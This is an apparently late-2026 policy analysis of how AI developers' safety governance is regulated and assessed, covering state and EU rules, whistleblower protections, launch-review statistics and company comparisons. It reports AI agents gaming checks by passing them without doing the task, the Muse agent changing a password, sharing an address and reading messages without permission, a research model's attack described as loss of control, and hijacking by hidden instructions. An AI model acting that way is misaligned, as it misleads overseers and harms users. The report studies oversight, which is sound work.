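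President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments go beyond disclosure, but they are voluntary. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards are settled. A developer with an existing safety team could meet the first commitment without changing who that team reports to, unless the January standards address reporting lines.

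| Rule | What the company must describe | What it must have or do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Internal governance, use of outside evaluators, handling of internal use | Follow its own framework, report incidents, run an anonymous reporting channel | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | Follow its own framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
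| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office | Separate responsibilities, adequate resources, outside evaluation with exceptions | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Not its main purpose | A safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, with control standards due by 31 January | None, because it is voluntary |

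The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million, while a single violation in California would cost the company less than an hour's revenue. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026, so it is not yet known how strictly it will interpret the provisions on independence.

State attorneys general enforce both American laws and can also take other legal action. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. ITPro quotes him as blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." These are allegations, but the case could reveal internal decisions that no transparency law requires a company to publish.

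### Whistleblowers

SB 53's most concrete structural requirement is that large developers give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The developer must give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and report the disclosures to its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a disclosure accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer must not report it to that person.

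The law also forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include most alignment evaluators. It protects them if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A concern that a model often tells users small lies might not meet this standard.

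SB 53 covers employees' disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR and Apollo Research are not on that list. OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October was partly over their contacts with an outside organisation, which the law would not clearly protect. Embedded assessors are not the developer's employees, so they have to rely on their contracts for protection.

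A developer can close this gap itself by promising in writing not to penalise anyone for a good-faith disclosure to an embedded assessor. Anthropic has encouraged staff to speak freely to METR, which is a good start, but a written promise would be safer for employees who fear retaliation.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so evaluators in New York depend on the state's general labour law. In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Under the Code of Practice, companies should also remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and should not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

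### Models that never go on sale

Developers' internal use of their own models is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe, and laws cover it unevenly. California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, but officials can compare them with the company's other statements.

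The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. The AI Act's recitals guide its interpretation, and one suggests that these duties do not cover a model used only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. A developer that kept a similar model for its own research could argue that it did not have to report it to the EU, at least until the model harmed someone outside the company.

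## Judging whether a developer's safeguards work

Legal duties and outside reviews produce many documents about safeguards, but most describe what a company intends to do. Records of what the company did when a safeguard conflicted with a launch are better evidence. A board member can demand these records and a regulator can sometimes compel the company to produce them, but a journalist has to reconstruct events from filings, court testimony and accounts from former staff.

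An assessor can judge each safeguard by the same method. The assessor picks several recent models, including at least one that the company never released, and traces each decision about them from the first test to the final choice about whether to launch. The company should not pick the models, because it would naturally offer its best cases.

### What to ask for

- **Dated criteria.** Ask for the text that applied to each model, its date, and the date of the first test result. A criterion written after that result is only a description of it.
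- **The share of launches delayed or refused.** The total should include updates, trials with a few customers, and models that someone withdrew before the safety group voted.
- **Overrides, with the reasons given at the time.** A company that reports none may have had no serious disagreements, or its staff may have stopped objecting.
- **Working days between the final results and the decision.** Suppose the tests flag 400 transcripts and each takes 20 minutes to read. Four evaluators need just over four working days. If the decision came after two, they had read fewer than half.
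- **Evaluator turnover.** Compare it with turnover in the rest of the company, and be careful with small teams. If 15% of all staff leave each year, a team of ten will lose three or more people about 18% of the time by chance alone.
- **Objections published unedited.** Ask the person who objected whether the published words are hers.
- **Problems found after release that the assessment missed.** Find out whether evaluators had looked for each problem. If they found it and the company launched anyway, the assessment worked and the decision needs explaining.

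### What a run of approvals proves

Suppose a safety body has approved 20 launches in a row. If a sound body would refuse one launch in ten, the probability that it would approve all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A body that approves everything would be certain to produce the same record, so the record is about eight times as likely from such a body as from a sound one.

How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they thought before. A journalist who considered the two equally likely should now put the chance of a rubber stamp at about 89%. A director who had put it at 20% should now put it at about 67%.

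A short record is much weaker evidence, since five approvals favour the conclusion that the body is a rubber stamp by only 1.7 to one. At one major model every 110 days, 20 launches take about six years, but an assessor can get a longer record by including decisions about updates and internal use. Conditions attached to approvals are also evidence, because a body that approved all 20 launches but made eight of them wait for another test is not a rubber stamp.

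The inference also weakens if the company withdraws weak models early. Suppose engineers drop most of them before the vote, so that a sound body would refuse only one in 50 of the models it sees. It would then approve 20 in a row about 67% of the time, and a rubber stamp would be only 1.5 times as likely to produce the same record. If engineers drop models because they expect a refusal, early withdrawal can be a sign that the body works. But managers might also withdraw a model to keep an awkward case off the record, so the assessor should ask who withdrew each one and why.

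A single refusal shows that a review body is not a pure rubber stamp, but the body may still refuse only when the company has little to lose. Suppose a sound body would refuse a bad model 90% of the time however much the company would lose, while a timid one would refuse it 80% of the time when the company loses little and 10% of the time when it loses a lot. The sound body is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the timid one to refuse when the loss is small, but nine times as likely when the loss is large, so a refusal that loses the company a lot is much stronger evidence that the body is sound.

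Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a relatively small commercial sacrifice for OpenAI, since the company had a recent substitute on sale. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's board committee formally asked for two delays is useful, but nobody outside the company knows how many launches the committee considered or what the delays cost.

Companies could also learn to stage refusals by submitting a model they have little interest in selling. A refusal is more convincing if the company had already announced a release date for the model.

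### Meta

At Meta, Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang both leads the development of AI models and approves their release. Under the April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer also oversees the whole testing and mitigation process and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the risk assessments. One passage of the framework lets either official approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

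The framework covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta has no fixed set of tests for these risks and instead chooses tests based on a model's abilities and the latest research. This is sensible when tests quickly stop being useful, but it leaves the choice to people who answer to the head of model development. Commercial considerations also appear in the rules themselves, where Meta promises tighter control of access to the weights of models at the most dangerous level only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

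Meta is also preparing a channel for confidential or anonymous complaints. All reports will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the framework makes no exception for complaints about either of them.

Other parts of Meta's framework are stronger. Meta promises to publish the reasons for each release, the time and resources spent on testing, and an account of the internal process that recommended the model. It also requires a preliminary assessment before it tries a more capable model on a small share of users. A trial of this kind in India bypassed the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft. All new launches at Meta must also undergo a separate risk review. An internal governance team checks compliance and the board of directors oversees it, but the framework gives the board no stated power over individual releases.

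People may do less of that company-wide review than its name suggests. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for product changes. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. But the documents showed it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. The report predates the current framework and concerns products more than frontier models. An assessor should ask what share of launch reviews a person now reads.

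In April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without making the weights public, a break with its earlier practice. Alexandr Wang said that testing early in training had flagged high risks, particularly in biology, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. The restriction was real, but Meta gave up relatively little, because a company that wants its own proprietary model has commercial reasons to keep the weights private anyway.

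The launch of Muse, an AI agent that operates apps for its users, was a harder test. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports that Meta had a version ready to release by April but spent months on its safety features. In August a rival agent from a 14-person start-up, Instinct, became popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg, afraid of falling behind, declared Muse ready despite the risks. Wang and the head of AI product knew of recent test failures, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released it on 8 September.

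Meta denies that pressure from Instinct drove the decision and points to the long delay. Zuckerberg made the same point on X a week after the launch, adding that independent experts and critics were reviewing the work of Meta's AI lab, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta could have been sincere about the reasons for the delay even if it ended the delay because of a competitor's success. To settle the question, Meta would have to show which test results improved between the delay and the launch.

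Muse later gave a user's address to a seller without permission and read another user's private messages. Meta's framework would not have stopped the launch over these failures, because they fall well short of catastrophe. The case still suggests that the Chief AI Officer's approval offers little protection if the chief executive has already decided to launch.

### xAI

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has published much less. Its risk management framework of August 2025 ties release to scores on certain benchmarks and allows xAI to restrict some functions to trusted users. It also allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the framework does not define how xAI reaches a release decision or who makes it.

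xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular risks and makes them responsible for reducing them. The framework names no advisory group, internal audit or oversight body that could challenge them. Employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. xAI also says it intends to publish benchmark results, information about its internal use of AI, and whether it has followed the framework.

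The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although a company can have safety staff without saying so. An outsider cannot judge whether the person who approved a model was independent without knowing who that person was. An assessor should start by asking xAI who approved its latest model and whether anyone else could have refused.

### Five developers compared

In this table, "shown" means that at least one real case is publicly known, whether or not it reflects well on the company. "Stated only" means that the company has published a rule or promise, but no case of it being applied is publicly known.

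| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated criteria | Shown | Shown | Stated only | Stated only | Stated only |
| Launches delayed or refused | Shown | Shown | Not public | Shown | Not public |
| Overrides with reasons | Stated only | Stated only | Not public | Stated only | Not public |
| Days between final results and decision | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
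| Evaluator turnover | Shown | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Objections published unedited | Stated only | Shown | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Problems the assessment missed | Shown | Shown | Not public | Stated only | Not public |

The evidence of dated criteria at OpenAI and Anthropic concerns dangerous capabilities. OpenAI judged Astra against a definition it had published 17 months earlier, and Anthropic applied its weapons threshold to Opus 4. Neither has published a pass mark for alignment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced the company's current framework on 8 April 2026, the same month Meta released Muse Spark, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff settled the thresholds before they knew the results.

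All three companies marked "shown" for delays held something back, but none publishes the share of launches it delays or refuses. Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning before it paused general release of new frontier models, according to the blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems*.

The entry for turnover at OpenAI is based on press coverage of named departures, not a published rate. In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches before he resigned, wrote that three and a half years had made him one of the longest-serving employees. This suggests high turnover among evaluators might partly reflect how young the whole company is.

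Anthropic gets credit for disclosing internal objections because it published its internal red team's review alongside its pilot risk report. OpenAI has agreed to let embedded assessors publish, subject to redactions, but has not published its Safety Advisory Group's dissents. Both companies have also disclosed problems they missed. OpenAI has described the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Anthropic has explained what its 24-hour review overlooked. Meta promises to update its safety reports after major incidents. Reporters have described Muse's failures after release but have not said whether its evaluators had foreseen them.

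Google DeepMind's column is nearly empty because the company discloses little, though it may have safeguards it hasn't disclosed. Its framework has also become vaguer about who decides. An earlier version named three councils, while the April 2026 version refers to "the appropriate governance function".

Adding up the entries into a score would be misleading, because a company that openly reports a missed problem gets the same mark as one whose failure came out in the press. The most useful next step is to ask each company for the items marked "not public", starting with the number of days between results and decision, which would be easy to disclose.

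### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its latest index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts gave letter grades against fixed descriptions of performance, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and not all of them graded every area.

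| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |

The governance grade is narrower than its name suggests, with one indicator on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing. The institute grades safety frameworks separately, looking at who decides, advises, audits and oversees, and at how the company identifies and treats risks. The comparison behind that second grade is more useful for finding out whether a safety group can stop a launch.

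The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public information and a voluntary survey, which xAI did not answer this time. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and may mistake poor disclosure for poor practice. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's summer reorganisation and the launch of Muse.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates developers' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in other high-risk industries. Risk governance was one of the four dimensions. Fixed criteria make the ratings easier to reproduce than a panel's impressions, but someone still has to choose the weights. A framework can also earn marks for including an independent committee, even if the committee never meets.

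The institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it appears. The institute's own panel sets its grades, but both organisations would probably overlook the same gaps.

### Cheating rates as a measure of outcomes

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test of how often AI agents cheat by passing a check without doing the task. It measures how models behave, regardless of their developers' rules. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of cases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8%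 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These differences are large and matter to customers, but they don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have better safeguards, because one company can rank near the top or the bottom depending on the model and the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, did best on another of the tracker's tests, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

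Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check. A good safety group might persuade the company to fix those rewards, but a training team might also fix them on its own because customers complain. The models also differ in size, age and ability, and a more capable model may cheat less because it can do more of the tasks honestly.

CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October, produced a different ranking. Opus 5.5 cheated least, in 11% of cases, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gemini reached 75% and Grok 78%. One of the test's creators said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so the rates depend partly on how the tester words the task. They also depend on how much of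 the cheating is detected. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest too. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, and OpenAI ranked first in its test. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Nvidia helped develop some of Gray Swan's other benchmarks, yet its open models did badly on this test, which is mildly reassuring. An assessor should still check whether a tester with no ties to OpenAI gets the same result.

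Comparing one company before and after it changes a safeguard would remove some of the differences between developers, but several things usually change at once. OpenAI altered its reporting lines, monitoring and security within a few months in 2026, so if cheating later fell, researchers could not tell which change had helped.

An assessor can judge the quality of a developer's internal assessments by comparing what its evaluators predicted with what others later found. Suppose one developer predicts before release that its model will cheat in 7% to 10% of cases on an outside test, and the result is 8%. Another predicts less than 0.5%, and the result is 2%. The first developer's model cheats more often, but its board can trust its evaluators' numbers because their prediction was accurate. Developers could give such predictions to an outside tester before each launch. After several models,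 assessors could tell from the errors whether a developer's evaluators tend to underestimate problems.
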